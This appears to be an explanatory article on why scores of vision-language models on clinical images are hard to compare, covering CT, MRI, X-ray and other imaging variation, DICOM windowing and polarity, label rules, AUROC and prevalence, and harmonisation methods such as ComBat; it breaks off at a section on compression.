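# Comparing vision-language models on clinical images: devices, image formats, metrics and datasets

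## What is tested, and why two scores may not be comparable

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that relates images and text. Some VLMs measure how well a sentence fits a picture. Others write text about the picture, as a chatbot does when a user uploads a photograph. In medicine, the pictures are X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound images, photographs of the retina and digitised slides of tissue. Each kind of imaging is called a modality. The text may be a radiologist's report, a clinical note or a doctor's question.

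Hospitals do not yet use VLMs widely, according to *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026), so most evidence about these models comes from tests on stored images. A researcher runs the model on images that already have reference answers and counts how often the model's answers match them. The resulting percentage can change even when the model stays the same, because it also depends on the scanners that took the images, the software that converted them into ordinary pictures, the people or programs that supplied the reference answers, and the formula used to calculate it.

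### Matching models and text-writing models

Image-text matching models descend from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Each training batch contained 32,768 real image-text pairs, and matching every image with every text gives about a billion combinations. Training adjusted both encoders so that the two lists came out similar for the real pairs and dissimilar for the rest.

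A user of such a model can sort images into categories that were not fixed in advance by writing a short description of each category and checking which one is closest to the image. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) does this with a model called CheXzero, trained on 377,110 chest X-rays and their radiology reports. To test for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air), CheXzero compares each X-ray with two texts, "consolidation" and "no consolidation", and converts the result into a probability. It outputs a number for each finding and does not generate text.

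Text-writing models, such as Google's MedGemma family of downloadable medical models, reply in sentences. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) explain in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* that an image encoder turns the picture into tokens, units that a language model can process alongside words, and the language model then writes a reply. General-purpose assistants also accept medical images. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) tested versions of GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude on such images through the companies' ordinary interfaces, along with MedGemma and other downloadable models.

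The two kinds overlap, since Google also offers MedGemma's image encoder separately as a matching model called MedSigLIP. Sellergren and colleagues caution that asking a text-writing model to classify an image may not show its best performance, and that a classifier built directly on the encoder's output may do better. A score for "MedGemma" therefore depends on which method the tester used.

### Three tasks

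In classification, the simplest task, the model indicates whether a finding is present, such as fluid around the lungs, a fracture, or damage to the retina from diabetes.

In visual question answering, the model receives an image and a question about it. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no, while open questions allow any reply. For open questions, some developers let the model choose from the answers that occur in the training data, which turns an open question into a long multiple-choice one. Sellergren and colleagues left such models out of their comparison for this reason, and they note that other teams report a single accuracy for open and closed questions combined.

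The third task is report generation, in which the model writes a radiology report. These reports usually have a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the radiologist's overall interpretation. Some models write only the findings, while others also write the impression, which is generally harder. Scorers may compare the model's wording with the original report, compare the medical facts in the two texts, or ask an expert.

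A percentage score on one of these tasks cannot be converted into a percentage score on another. In *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept every result on its own scale and declined to combine figures from different datasets or test procedures.

### One chest X-ray, from scanner to score

Suppose an emergency department doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient who is short of breath, to look for a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Some years later, researchers use the image to test a vision-language model (VLM).

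Variation begins when the image is acquired. For a chest X-ray, a technologist positions the patient, and the machine records how much radiation passes through the chest. The beam may enter from the back, front or side, and the machine's maker, the exposure and the built-in processing vary between hospitals. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Medical Vision-Language Models* that CT scanners record density on a standard scale, MRI has no standard brightness scale, and an ultrasound image depends on the person holding the probe.

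The machine saves its result as a DICOM file, the standard format of clinical imaging, which holds the pixel values and a header describing the patient, the device and the settings. MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays, supplied CheXzero's training data. It was drawn from 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 patients at a Boston hospital (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*). Researchers can obtain the collection as DICOM files or as JPEG copies, which take up about an eighth of the space, by the sizes given in *ISLE* (2023), because the compression discards detail.

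Rendering converts the stored values into the picture that goes to the model. In the process, software may swap light and dark, stretch the contrast or shrink the image. *Collaborative Training of Medical Artificial Intelligence Models with non-uniform Labels* (2022) reduced every X-ray to 512 by 512 pixels, whereas MedGemma takes images of 896 by 896.

Testers also choose the prompt, the text that accompanies the picture, such as "Is there a pleural effusion? Answer yes or no." They decide its wording, the order of any answer options, and whether to include the patient's history. They also choose settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the reply. Google's team set the temperature to zero for MedGemma on medical questions and left the other models at their defaults. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) argues that a single score is not enough, and that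 developers should also report how much it changes when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning.

If the model answers with a probability, the tester needs a threshold above which it counts as a yes, and if it answers with a sentence, the tester needs a rule for reading it. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* counted a reply such as "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) as "absent" even when it lacked the expected tag. Two of the models, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, never produced the tag, so their scores depended entirely on this rule. The paper counted requests that kept failing as unreadable output.

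The tester marks the answer against the reference standard, which supplies the answers presumed correct. Medical researchers long called this the gold standard, and *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* attributes the change of name to doubts about whether such standards deserved that much trust. Radiologists can rarely reread hundreds of thousands of X-rays, so a program extracts labels from the original radiology reports. CheXpert, another large chest X-ray collection, has program-made labels for 14 observations, and radiologists labelled only the validation and test sets, of 200 and 500 studies, according to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*.

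Suppose a patient's report reads "possible small effusion" and the labeling program marks the finding as uncertain. *Collaborative Training of Medical Artificial Intelligence Models with non-uniform Labels* counted uncertain findings as negative, while *RTEX*, which also used MIMIC-CXR, counted them as positive. A model that answers "yes" is wrong under the first rule and right under the second.

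A metric summarises many right and wrong answers in one figure, which testers usually average over several findings. The choice of findings affects the average, because a model may recognise effusions easily and fractures hardly at all. Google's team averaged over five findings for some of its chest X-ray tests and over three different ones for another. The average also depends on the weighting. A macro average gives every finding equal weight, while a micro average pools all the answers, so common findings count for more.

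### Sensitivity, specificity, prevalence and AUROC

Most metrics for yes-or-no questions are calculated from a table of four counts. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, on scans done for another reason. The software has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%, and 3% of patients have an embolism. For 10,000 patients, those percentages give the following counts.

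| | Embolism present | Embolism absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 282 | 485 | 767 |
| Software does not flag it | 18 | 9,215 | 9,233 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who test positive, here 282 of 300, or 94%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who test negative, here 9,215 of 9,700, or 95%. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the condition, here 300 of 10,000, or 3%.

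Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is also 95%, but software that never flagged anything would be right 97% of the time. A doctor looking at a flagged scan needs to know the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. Here, 282 of the 767 flags are correct, so the precision is 37%.

With the same software and a prevalence of 50%, the precision rises to 95%. Klontzas and colleagues write that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence of about 50%, mainly because this keeps the number of patients manageable. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* stresses that researchers set a study's prevalence when they select cases, so it need not match that of any real group of patients. Sensitivity and specificity do not shift with prevalence in this way, since each uses only one column of the table.

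Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. A case with a score of 0.6 is positive if the threshold is 0.5 and negative if it is 0.7. Each threshold gives its own counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the resulting sensitivity and specificity are together called an operating point. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more missed cases.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two patients with an effusion score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without score 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order (only 0.4 against 0.6 is wrong), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC needs graded scores, which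 a matching model produces, but a text-writing model that answers only "yes" or "no" has a single operating point and no curve.

### An invented case: 84% and 73%

Two research groups might each publish a paper on pleural effusion, one reporting an accuracy of 84% for its model and the other 73% for a different model. If both papers give only the model's name and the number of X-rays, readers can't tell from these scores which model is better.

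A difference in prevalence alone could produce the gap between 73% and 84%. A single model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 86% has an accuracy of 73% on a test set in which half the patients have an effusion, and 84% on one in which 8% do. The handling of uncertain labels could also produce the gap. Suppose 11 of every 100 cases carry an uncertain label, the model answers "yes" to all 11, and it gets 73 of the other 89 right. Its accuracy is 73% if uncertain labels count as negative and 84% if they count as positive. The gap might also arise if one group's images came from a fixed machine and the other's from portable units at the bedside, or if one group discarded unreadable replies and the other marked them wrong. The model with 73% could even be the better of the two, and neither paper reports enough for a reader to tell which model is better or what caused the gap.

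Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, planned to combine the results of 18 studies statistically but dropped the plan because the patients and outcomes differed too much. Sellergren and colleagues warn under their table of report-writing scores that the figures may not be directly comparable, because studies included and excluded different cases.

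Buyers have to choose between products even when their scores are not comparable. In September 2026, DeepHealth obtained clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The software is built on a foundation model, a broadly trained model that developers adapt to particular jobs. Companies are also developing products that draft whole reports. The FDA has granted one from Aidoc, which would cover more than 100 findings, its breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). A rival, Harrison.ai, has announced the same designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

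A radiology department comparing such products wants to know which one would miss the fewest collapsed lungs among its own patients, on its own machines. A clinician who sees a flag wants to know how often flags are right. Klontzas and colleagues describe the current situation as "buyer beware", with users left to work out how useful a product is from metrics that vendors do not report in a standard way. Kitamura, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, advise purchasers to check which patients a product's figures come from, but note that this information is not always easy to find. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* advises each hospital to test a product on its own representative images before using it. This is sound advice, but no hospital can test every product on the market, so each has to use the published figures to choose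 which ones to test.

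## How scanners and acquisition settings change an image

To interpret a published score, a hospital needs to know whether its own machines produce images like the test images. Two scanners can produce clearly different images of the same patient, and so can a single scanner if a technologist changes one setting.

### CT

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and software reconstructs the measurements into a stack of cross-sections, or slices. Each slice consists of small blocks of tissue (voxels), and each voxel has a value in Hounsfield units (HU). The value expresses how strongly the tissue weakens X-rays, compared with water and air:

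$$\text{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_\text{water}}{\mu_\text{water} - \mu_\text{air}}$$

Here μ is the attenuation coefficient, the rate at which a material weakens the beam. Water is 0 and air is −1000 on every scanner. Lung is several hundred units below zero, muscle is around 50 and dense bone can exceed 1,000. Because the formula divides by the attenuation of known substances, much of the difference between machines cancels out. *Quantitative X-ray phase contrast computed tomography with grating interferometry* judges the resulting agreement between machines good enough for reliable diagnosis.

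The cancellation is incomplete because μ depends on the energy of the X-rays, which the tube voltage controls. Levine, Peskin and colleagues (2018), in *Preliminary X-ray CT investigation to link Hounsfield unit measurements*, therefore argue that a value in Hounsfield units needs a stated voltage. Van de Kleut, Buckley and Ali (2025), in *Evaluating the use of diagnostic CT with flattening filter free beams*, scanned a phantom, a test object of known composition, at three voltages on one Philips scanner. It gave these readings in HU:

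| Material in the phantom | 100 kV | 120 kV | 140 kV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light lung | −696 | −691 | −691 |
| Water | −2 | −5 | −6 |
| Inner bone | 260 | 222 | 199 |
| Dense bone | 1,387 | 1,192 | 1,081 |

At a fixed 120 kV, scanners from three makers differed by at most 50 HU, so voltage had about six times as much effect as the maker. In Van de Kleut and colleagues' radiotherapy planning, the average calculated doses changed by no more than 0.3%. Similar shifts matter more for muscle density, which doctors use to assess frailty. According to *Artificial intelligence-driven assessment of sarcopenia in orthopedic geriatrics*, lower voltages raise measured muscle density by 14–40%, and contrast dye raises it by 19–57% once it reaches the veins.

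Lowering the radiation dose means fewer X-ray photons reach the detector, which makes the image grainier. Halving the dose raises the noise by about 40%. Noise can hide a liver tumour that differs from the surrounding tissue by 20 or 30 HU, but is less likely to hide a solid lung nodule (a small lump), which differs from the lung by hundreds of HU.

The reconstruction kernel is a filter that the software applies when it builds the slices. A sharp kernel brings out edges and amplifies noise, and a smooth one does the reverse. Krishnan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing the National Lung Screening Trial*, measured the effect on percent emphysema, the share of lung voxels below −950 HU, which estimates how much lung tissue has broken down. They used scans from a large American lung cancer screening trial. For many participants, the trial's archive holds the same scan reconstructed with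 both kinds of kernel, so the patient, breath and dose are identical. The sharp kernel gave a higher percent emphysema, typically by 9 to 28 percentage points depending on the pair of kernels.

Noise accounts for much of this gap. Suppose a patch of healthy lung has a true value of −900 HU. If the noise has a standard deviation of 25 HU, about 2% of the voxels fall below −950 HU by chance. At 50 HU, about 16% do, and the healthy lung appears to have emphysema.

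Slice thickness affects small objects most. A voxel's value is an average over everything inside it, so a nodule thinner than the slice blends with the lung above and below it, an effect called partial-volume averaging. Suppose a 50 HU nodule fills 2 mm of a 5 mm slice, and lung at −850 HU fills the rest. The voxel's value is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × (−850) = −490 HU. Siddiki, Gallego Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a lung nodule volumetry tool for quality assurance assessment*, class nodules below −400 HU as subsolid, a hazy type that doctors follow up differently. A thick slice could therefore change a nodule's classification as well as blur its outline.

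Slice thickness can also affect how many nodules software detects. In *Performance of a deep-learning-based lung nodule detection system*, software found 150 of 188 nodules on 5 mm slices, 172 on 1 mm slices and 163 on 0.25 mm slices. The count fell at 0.25 mm probably because very thin slices are noisier.

### MRI

An MRI scanner records radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in a strong magnetic field. The operator chooses a sequence, a program of radio pulses and pauses. For a basic sequence, the spin echo, the brightness of a voxel is approximately

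$$S = k \, \rho \, (1 - e^{-TR/T_1}) \, e^{-TE/T_2}$$

where ρ is the density of hydrogen, and T₁ and T₂ are properties of the tissue that describe how quickly its signal recovers and fades. The operator sets the two timings, TR and TE. The factor k combines the receiving coil, the amplifier and the scaling in the maker's software. No standard substance has an agreed brightness, so k does not cancel as the scanner's characteristics largely do in the Hounsfield formula. White matter might have a value of 300 on one machine and 600 on another, and neither is wrong. As *Construction of a Structurally Unbiased Brain Template with High Image Quality* explains, MRI values start at zero and have no upper limit, and what matters is the contrast between tissues.

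MRI contrast also varies with the sequence and the field strength. Fluid is dark on a T₁-weighted image and bright on a T₂-weighted one. A stroke can be bright on a diffusion-weighted image, which tracks the movement of water, while a T₁-weighted image taken minutes later looks normal. T₁ is longer in a stronger field, so the same scan timings give different contrast at 1.5 tesla and at 3 tesla. Traces of old bleeding in the brain are also easier to see at 3 tesla, so a radiologist may count more of them in the same patient.

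Rescaling each scan's intensities to between 0 and 1 is a common remedy for differences between scanners. *Comparison of intensity normalization methods in prostate, brain, and breast cancer* tested this on brain images from three sites. Afterward, average brightness still differed between every pair of sites and between 1.5 and 3 tesla scanners, but not between GE and Siemens machines.

### X-rays

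The heart looks larger on a portable chest X-ray than on a standard one. For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters from the back. A patient who is too ill to stand has a portable X-ray in bed, with the detector behind the back and the beam entering from the front. The heart is near the front of the chest, so it is farther from the detector in a portable X-ray, and the X-ray tube is usually closer to the patient. Both differences magnify the heart in the image.

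Suppose a heart is 14 cm wide in a chest 28.5 cm wide. In the standard view, the tube is 180 cm from the detector and the heart is 8 cm from it, so the heart's shadow is 14 × 180/172 = 14.7 cm wide. In the portable view, with the tube at 100 cm and the heart 14 cm from the detector, the shadow is 14 × 100/86 = 16.3 cm wide. The chest's shadow also grows, but by less. If the chest's widest part is 11 cm from the detector in both views, the heart takes up 48% of the chest's width in the standard image and 51% in the portable one, which is above the 50% threshold doctors commonly use to call a heart enlarged.

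Lying down also changes how a finding looks. In a standing patient, a pleural effusion collects at the bottom of the chest and blunts the sharp corner beside the diaphragm. In a patient lying flat, the fluid spreads behind the lung and appears as a faint haze, and air from a collapsed lung rises to the front of the chest, where it is easy to miss.

Manufacturers also process X-rays before storing them, for example by sharpening edges or evening out the contrast between lung and spine. *AdverX-Ray* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) shows how distinctive each machine's images are. The team trained a small network on chest X-rays from one machine and tested whether it could tell them from other machines' images, in an archive with 29 models. The average AUROC over five such machines was 96.2%, though differences between the machines' patients may have helped the network. In a second experiment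 without patients, the team X-rayed the same clock on a single Philips system, and the network almost perfectly detected changes in dose and distance that a non-specialist usually cannot see.

### Ultrasound, retinal photographs and tissue slides

An ultrasound machine calculates depth from the time an echo takes to return, assuming that sound travels through tissue at 1,540 metres per second. Distances on the image therefore have a physical unit, but brightness does not, because it depends on the probe and on the gain, the amplification that the operator sets. For this reason, doctors often judge liver fat by comparing the liver's brightness with the kidney's. High-frequency probes show finer detail but do not reach as deep. If the operator angles the probe so that the image misses the tip of the heart, the main pumping chamber looks shorter than it is, and its calculated volume is too small.

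A desktop retinal camera typically photographs about 45 degrees of the retina. A phone with a lens attachment often captures a narrower area, with more glare and less even lighting. Fragile new blood vessels, a sign of advanced diabetic eye disease, may lie outside a narrow photograph. Early disease shows up as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. A 45-degree photograph covers about 13 mm of retina, so a microaneurysm 50 micrometres wide spans about 12 pixels in an image 3,000 pixels across. In an image 1,000 pixels across, it spans only about 4 pixels and is hard to tell from a speck of dust.

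Slide scanners photograph thin slices of stained tissue through a microscope. A common setting gives 0.25 micrometres per pixel and a faster one gives 0.5, so a cell nucleus 8 micrometres wide spans 32 pixels at the first setting and 16 at the second. Pathologists grade some tumours by counting dividing cells, which are harder to recognise at the coarser setting or when the tissue is slightly out of focus. Colour varies with the scanner and the laboratory, because laboratories mix and time their stains differently.

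### Why one metric does not fit every device

Differences in scanners and acquisition settings also affect the metrics, most simply lengths measured in pixels. Suppose a CT slice has 512 by 512 pixels. Each pixel is 0.70 mm wide if the software reconstructs an area 36 cm wide, and 0.35 mm wide if it reconstructs only 18 cm. A 6 mm nodule is then about 9 pixels wide in the first image and 17 in the second, although both come from the same scan.

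*MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for measuring things on medical images. It includes only image types whose file headers give physical spacing, and its prompts state the pixel size, adjusted for how each model resizes its input. Even so, models without extra training misjudged tumour sizes by 50% to 117% on average. The benchmark also excludes targets less than 10 pixels across in any direction, so the 6 mm nodule would count in the 18 cm image but not in the 36 cm one. On an X-ray, the header usually gives the pixel size at the detector, so an accurate measurement of the heart's shadow still overstates the size of the heart.

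Testers often measure how well a model locates a finding by box overlap, which is the area shared by the model's box and the reference box divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose the reference box is 8 pixels square and the model's box is the same size but 2 pixels too far right and 2 too low. The boxes share 36 pixels and cover 92, an overlap of 39%. At twice the resolution, the reference box is 16 pixels square, and the same 2-pixel error gives an overlap of 62%. Many tests count an overlap above 50% as a success, so this error would fail on the lower-resolution scanner and pass on the other. Yao and colleagues found that small targets were the main weakness of the models they tested.

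Intensity thresholds have the same problem, as the emphysema measurements show, though some are less affected by changes in settings. *Artificial intelligence-driven assessment of sarcopenia in orthopedic geriatrics* reports that muscle area is stable when the software counts everything from −29 to 150 HU as muscle, but that measures based on average density or a narrow range are not. A wide range still includes most muscle voxels after a modest shift in intensity. On MRI, a fixed threshold does not have a consistent meaning across machines.

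A finding can also be missing from the image the model receives. A chest CT 30 cm long has 300 slices at 1 mm, and a 6 mm nodule appears on about 6 of them. If a tester takes the label "nodule" from the radiologist's report on the whole scan and shows the model one random slice, the label is wrong about 98% of the time. With 5 mm slices, the nodule appears on two or three of 60, so the share of wrong labels depends on slice thickness.

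### Fixing the settings in advance

Hospitals can reduce these differences by agreeing on how to scan. The Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA), an initiative of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), wrote profiles for this purpose. QIBA's *Small Lung Nodule Assessment in CT Screening Profile* (2023) covers solid nodules 6 to 10 mm wide. It calls for slices of 1.25 mm or less with no gaps between them, and for a full breath held the same way each time. It also sets limits that a hospital checks by scanning a phantom. Readings for air and acrylic must be within 35 HU of the correct value, noise must not exceed 50 HU, and distortion must stay below 0.3 mm. Most of these rules concern the quality of the resulting image, so scanner makers can use different settings to meet them.

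In return, the profile states how precise the measurements will be. For a 6 mm nodule, repeated volume measurements have a standard deviation of 29% of the volume. The difference between two measurements varies √2 times as much, so a measured change must exceed 1.96 × √2 × 29%, or about 80%, to be considered real with 95% confidence. A 6 mm nodule reaches that limit when it grows to 7.3 mm. For a 10 mm nodule, the limit is 39%. QIBA notes that better scanners can be considerably more precise, since the figures have to hold for a wide range of scanner models.

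RSNA (2023) planned to hand QIBA's governance to a new committee in December 2023. *Advancing precision medicine through quantitative imaging* (Carey) reports that an independent successor, the Quantitative Medical Imaging Coalition, began work in November 2025. The coalition has 15 committees for MRI, CT, nuclear imaging and ultrasound, and hopes to expand beyond radiology. It wants makers to build the agreed settings into their scanners' menus. One obstacle is that some of the settings that matter are in reconstruction software that makers keep secret for commercial reasons.

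### Correcting for the scanner afterwards

Most benchmarks use images that hospitals took years earlier for other reasons, so benchmark builders cannot choose the settings. They usually cannot reconstruct the scans with another kernel either, because hospitals rarely keep the raw measurements for long. The archive Krishnan and colleagues used covers a single trial, but its scans come from 33 institutions and 23 scanner models, and their descriptions contain 41,019 combinations of settings. Builders can still discard unusual scans and correct the rest.

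Krishnan and colleagues started with 195,373 scans and kept 105,191, leaving out all Toshiba scans because their noise had a different texture. They then trained a neural network to make images from one kernel look like images from another. The gap in percent emphysema between paired sharp and smooth versions shrank from 9–28 points to 1–3. They also filled in muscle and fat outside the scanner's field of view. This helps researchers who measure body composition, but a benchmark that used such images would partly test models on generated tissue.

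ComBat, a statistical method that researchers first developed for gene data, corrects measurements. It assumes that each scanner, or each site, shifts a measurement by a fixed amount and stretches or shrinks its spread. For patient *j* at site *i* and measurement *v*, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex at one point, the model is

$$y_{ijv} = \alpha_v + x_{ij}^{\top}\beta_v + \gamma_{iv} + \delta_{iv}\,\varepsilon_{ijv}$$

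Here α is the overall average, *x* holds the patient's characteristics, such as age and diagnosis, and β gives their effects. The additive site term is γ, the multiplicative site term is δ, and ε is the remaining variation between patients. ComBat estimates these quantities, removes the two site terms and keeps the rest:

$$y^{*}_{ijv} = \frac{y_{ijv} - \hat\alpha_v - x_{ij}^{\top}\hat\beta_v - \hat\gamma_{iv}}{\hat\delta_{iv}} + \hat\alpha_v + x_{ij}^{\top}\hat\beta_v$$

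Suppose a patient's cortex measures 3.0 mm, and the model expects 2.5 mm for someone of that age and diagnosis. If the site adds 0.2 mm (γ) and multiplies the spread by 1.5 (δ), ComBat's corrected value is (3.0 − 2.5 − 0.2)/1.5 + 2.5 = 2.7 mm. For sites with few patients, ComBat makes the estimates of γ and δ more stable by using all the measurements from that site.

Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction*, tested ComBat on 2,108 brain scans from 58 sites with one scanner each. Before correction, average cortical thickness differed between scanners in 92% of voxels, after allowing for age, sex, diagnosis and a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. After correction, it differed in less than 0.5%. This confirms that ComBat removes the differences it was designed to find, but not that the scanners caused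 all of them.

ComBat needs measurements that mean the same thing in every patient, so Reinhardt and colleagues first aligned all the brains to a common template and reduced each image to a coarse grid of 27,000 voxels. Chest X-rays are harder to align so closely, and vision-language models need detailed images. ComBat is therefore more useful in tests of these models for correcting the measurements they produce than for preparing the images they receive.

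The main objection to ComBat is that it can remove real differences between groups of patients. Suppose one site is a memory clinic where everyone has Alzheimer's disease, another scans only healthy volunteers, and the cortex is on average 0.3 mm thinner at the clinic. If the model leaves out diagnosis, ComBat treats the 0.3 mm as a scanner effect and removes it, including any part caused by the disease. Including diagnosis does not help, because disease and scanner are confounded: either one, or any mixture of the two, would explain the gap equally well. Separating them would require scanning the same people on both machines.

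This extreme case does not arise in Reinhardt and colleagues' data, because 52 of the 58 sites had patients with Alzheimer's disease and 55 had healthy participants. A benchmark that combines a screening programme with an emergency department may have much less overlap. Including the diagnosis in the correction would create another problem, because the corrected data would then depend on the answer the model is supposed to find.

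## Turning a stored scan into the picture the model sees

Most VLMs cannot take the pixel values in a DICOM file directly as input. Their image encoders expect an ordinary picture with 256 levels of brightness, usually in three colour channels, while a DICOM file typically stores 12 to 16 bits per pixel, or 4,096 to 65,536 possible values. Rendering software converts the file in several steps, and at each one the tester either picks a setting or accepts a default.

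### Rescaling, windowing and polarity

For CT, the software first converts stored values to Hounsfield units, using a slope and an intercept from the file header:

$$\text{HU} = \text{slope} \times \text{stored value} + \text{intercept}$$

With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1024, a stored value of 1064 becomes 40 HU, a typical value for soft tissue.

The software then spreads a window, a chosen part of the HU scale, over the 256 greys. For a window with centre *C* and width *W*, the grey level is

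$$g = 255 \times \frac{\text{HU} - C + W/2}{W}$$

Results below 0 become 0 (black) and results above 255 become 255 (white). The same 40 HU tissue can come out mid-grey, nearly white or dark:

| Rendering | Range shown (HU) | Grey level of 40 HU | Difference between tissues 30 HU apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-tissue window (centre 40, width 400) | −160 to 240 | 128 | 19 levels |
| Lung window (centre −600, width 1,500) | −1,350 to 150 | 236 | 5 levels |
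| Full 12-bit range | −1,024 to 3,071 | 66 | 2 levels |

In the soft-tissue window, a faint liver tumour is clearly a different grey from the tissue around it, but over the full range it is almost invisible. Rounding the full range to 8 bits also loses information, because each grey level covers 16 HU and two tissues 10 HU apart can end up identical. However, the soft-tissue window turns everything below −160 HU black, so a hazy lung nodule at −600 HU disappears into the lung around it.

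Soft-tissue windows can have different settings in different papers. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) used a centre of 40 HU and a width of 400 HU for the soft tissue in the middle of the chest. *DeepTumorVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about tumours on CT, used 50 and 400 for the abdomen, and *RadAgent* (2026), a system that reads chest CT with the help of software tools, has an abdominal preset of 60 and 350. With these settings, tissue at 40 HU gets a grey level of 128, 121 and 113 respectively on a 0–255 scale. These differences are small compared with the difference between a soft-tissue window and a lung window, but readers can't work out the exact grey levels if a paper reports only "a soft-tissue window".

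Skipping the rescaling step does far more damage. If software applies the soft-tissue window directly to the stored value of 1064, the tissue appears pure white, as does almost everything else in the body except the lungs.

X-rays have no Hounsfield scale, so the header may instead supply a window or a look-up table, which lists the display value for each stored value. In *Zero-shot large vision-language model prompting for automated bone identification in paleoradiology*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) prepared X-rays of excavated skeletons by applying the window in each header, setting every image so that bone appeared bright, and stretching the result to run from 0 to 255. If a script skips the window and only stretches the image, a metal marker or a pacemaker can set the top of the scale and squeeze the anatomy into the darker greys.

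Polarity is the direction of the brightness scale. Higher values are brighter in a file tagged MONOCHROME2 and darker in one tagged MONOCHROME1. Software that ignores the tag turns a MONOCHROME1 chest X-ray into a negative, with white lungs and black ribs. *MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026), which describes a prototype that drafts X-ray reports, warns that skipping any of these conversions causes no error message and trains a model on images that a radiologist would not recognise. One audit did find radiographs with reversed polarity.

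MRI has no agreed windows, so testers often set the limits from each scan's own values. *Think More or Look Again?* (2026), a study of MRI diagnosis with VLMs, clipped each volume at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of all its values so that very bright blood vessels would not reduce the contrast of other tissue. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* used the same percentiles but left out voxels with a value of zero, which are mostly empty background. If background fills 80% of a volume, the top 0.5% of all voxels is the top 2.5% of the tissue, so the first method turns five times as much tissue pure white as the second. A tumour that has absorbed contrast dye may be among the brightest tissue and could lose its internal detail.

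### Tests of different windows

A colour image has three channels, so software can put a different window in each. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google's model receives CT slices with the soft-tissue range (−135 to 215 HU) in the green channel and other ranges in red and blue. The colours look strange to a person, but the image keeps contrast that a single grey window would discard.

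*Representation geometry shapes task performance in vision-language modeling for CT enterography* (2026) compared several ways of presenting small-bowel CT scans to a VLM. Putting three windows in three channels gave the best accuracy, 56.8%, on a task where guessing gives 33%. Adding front and side views to the usual cross-sections lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points.

Preprocessing had a larger effect on software that outlines strokes on CT, although this software is not a VLM. *Clinically-Informed Preprocessing Improves Stroke Segmentation in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) combined a custom window with a further adjustment of intensities, and this preprocessing alone raised the average overlap with the reference outline from 16.2% to 22.4%. Both figures are low, but the relative gain is more than a third.

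Glöckler and Ropinski (2026), in *XGLASS*, found that the effect of a window can depend on the metric. Their small neural network ranks the 240 slices of a chest CT by how likely each is to show a given finding, so that a VLM can process fewer of them. Its input is a single front view, made by averaging the CT values from front to back. They trained and tested the network with three windows. A relevant slice appeared among the ten top-ranked ones in 46.2% of the 316 test cases with the lung window, 51.9% with the soft-tissue window and 56.3% with a wide window. The AUROC over all slices was 0.78 with each window, so it did not show this difference.

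Glöckler and Ropinski also checked whether rendering affected the VLMs that looked at the selected slices. Their main experiment put three windows in the colour channels, while the check repeated one wide window, from −1,024 to 1,024 HU, in all three. They report that scores rose in both when only the models' answers on the selected slices counted. But the scores they quote for the check, 0.414 for MedGemma and 0.441 for Lingshu, are identical to those from the main experiment. Two different renderings are unlikely to give both models the same scores to three decimal places, so the figures probably come from the main experiment. The check therefore suggests that the trend holds under both renderings but doesn't show how much rendering changed the scores.

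### Compression and resizing

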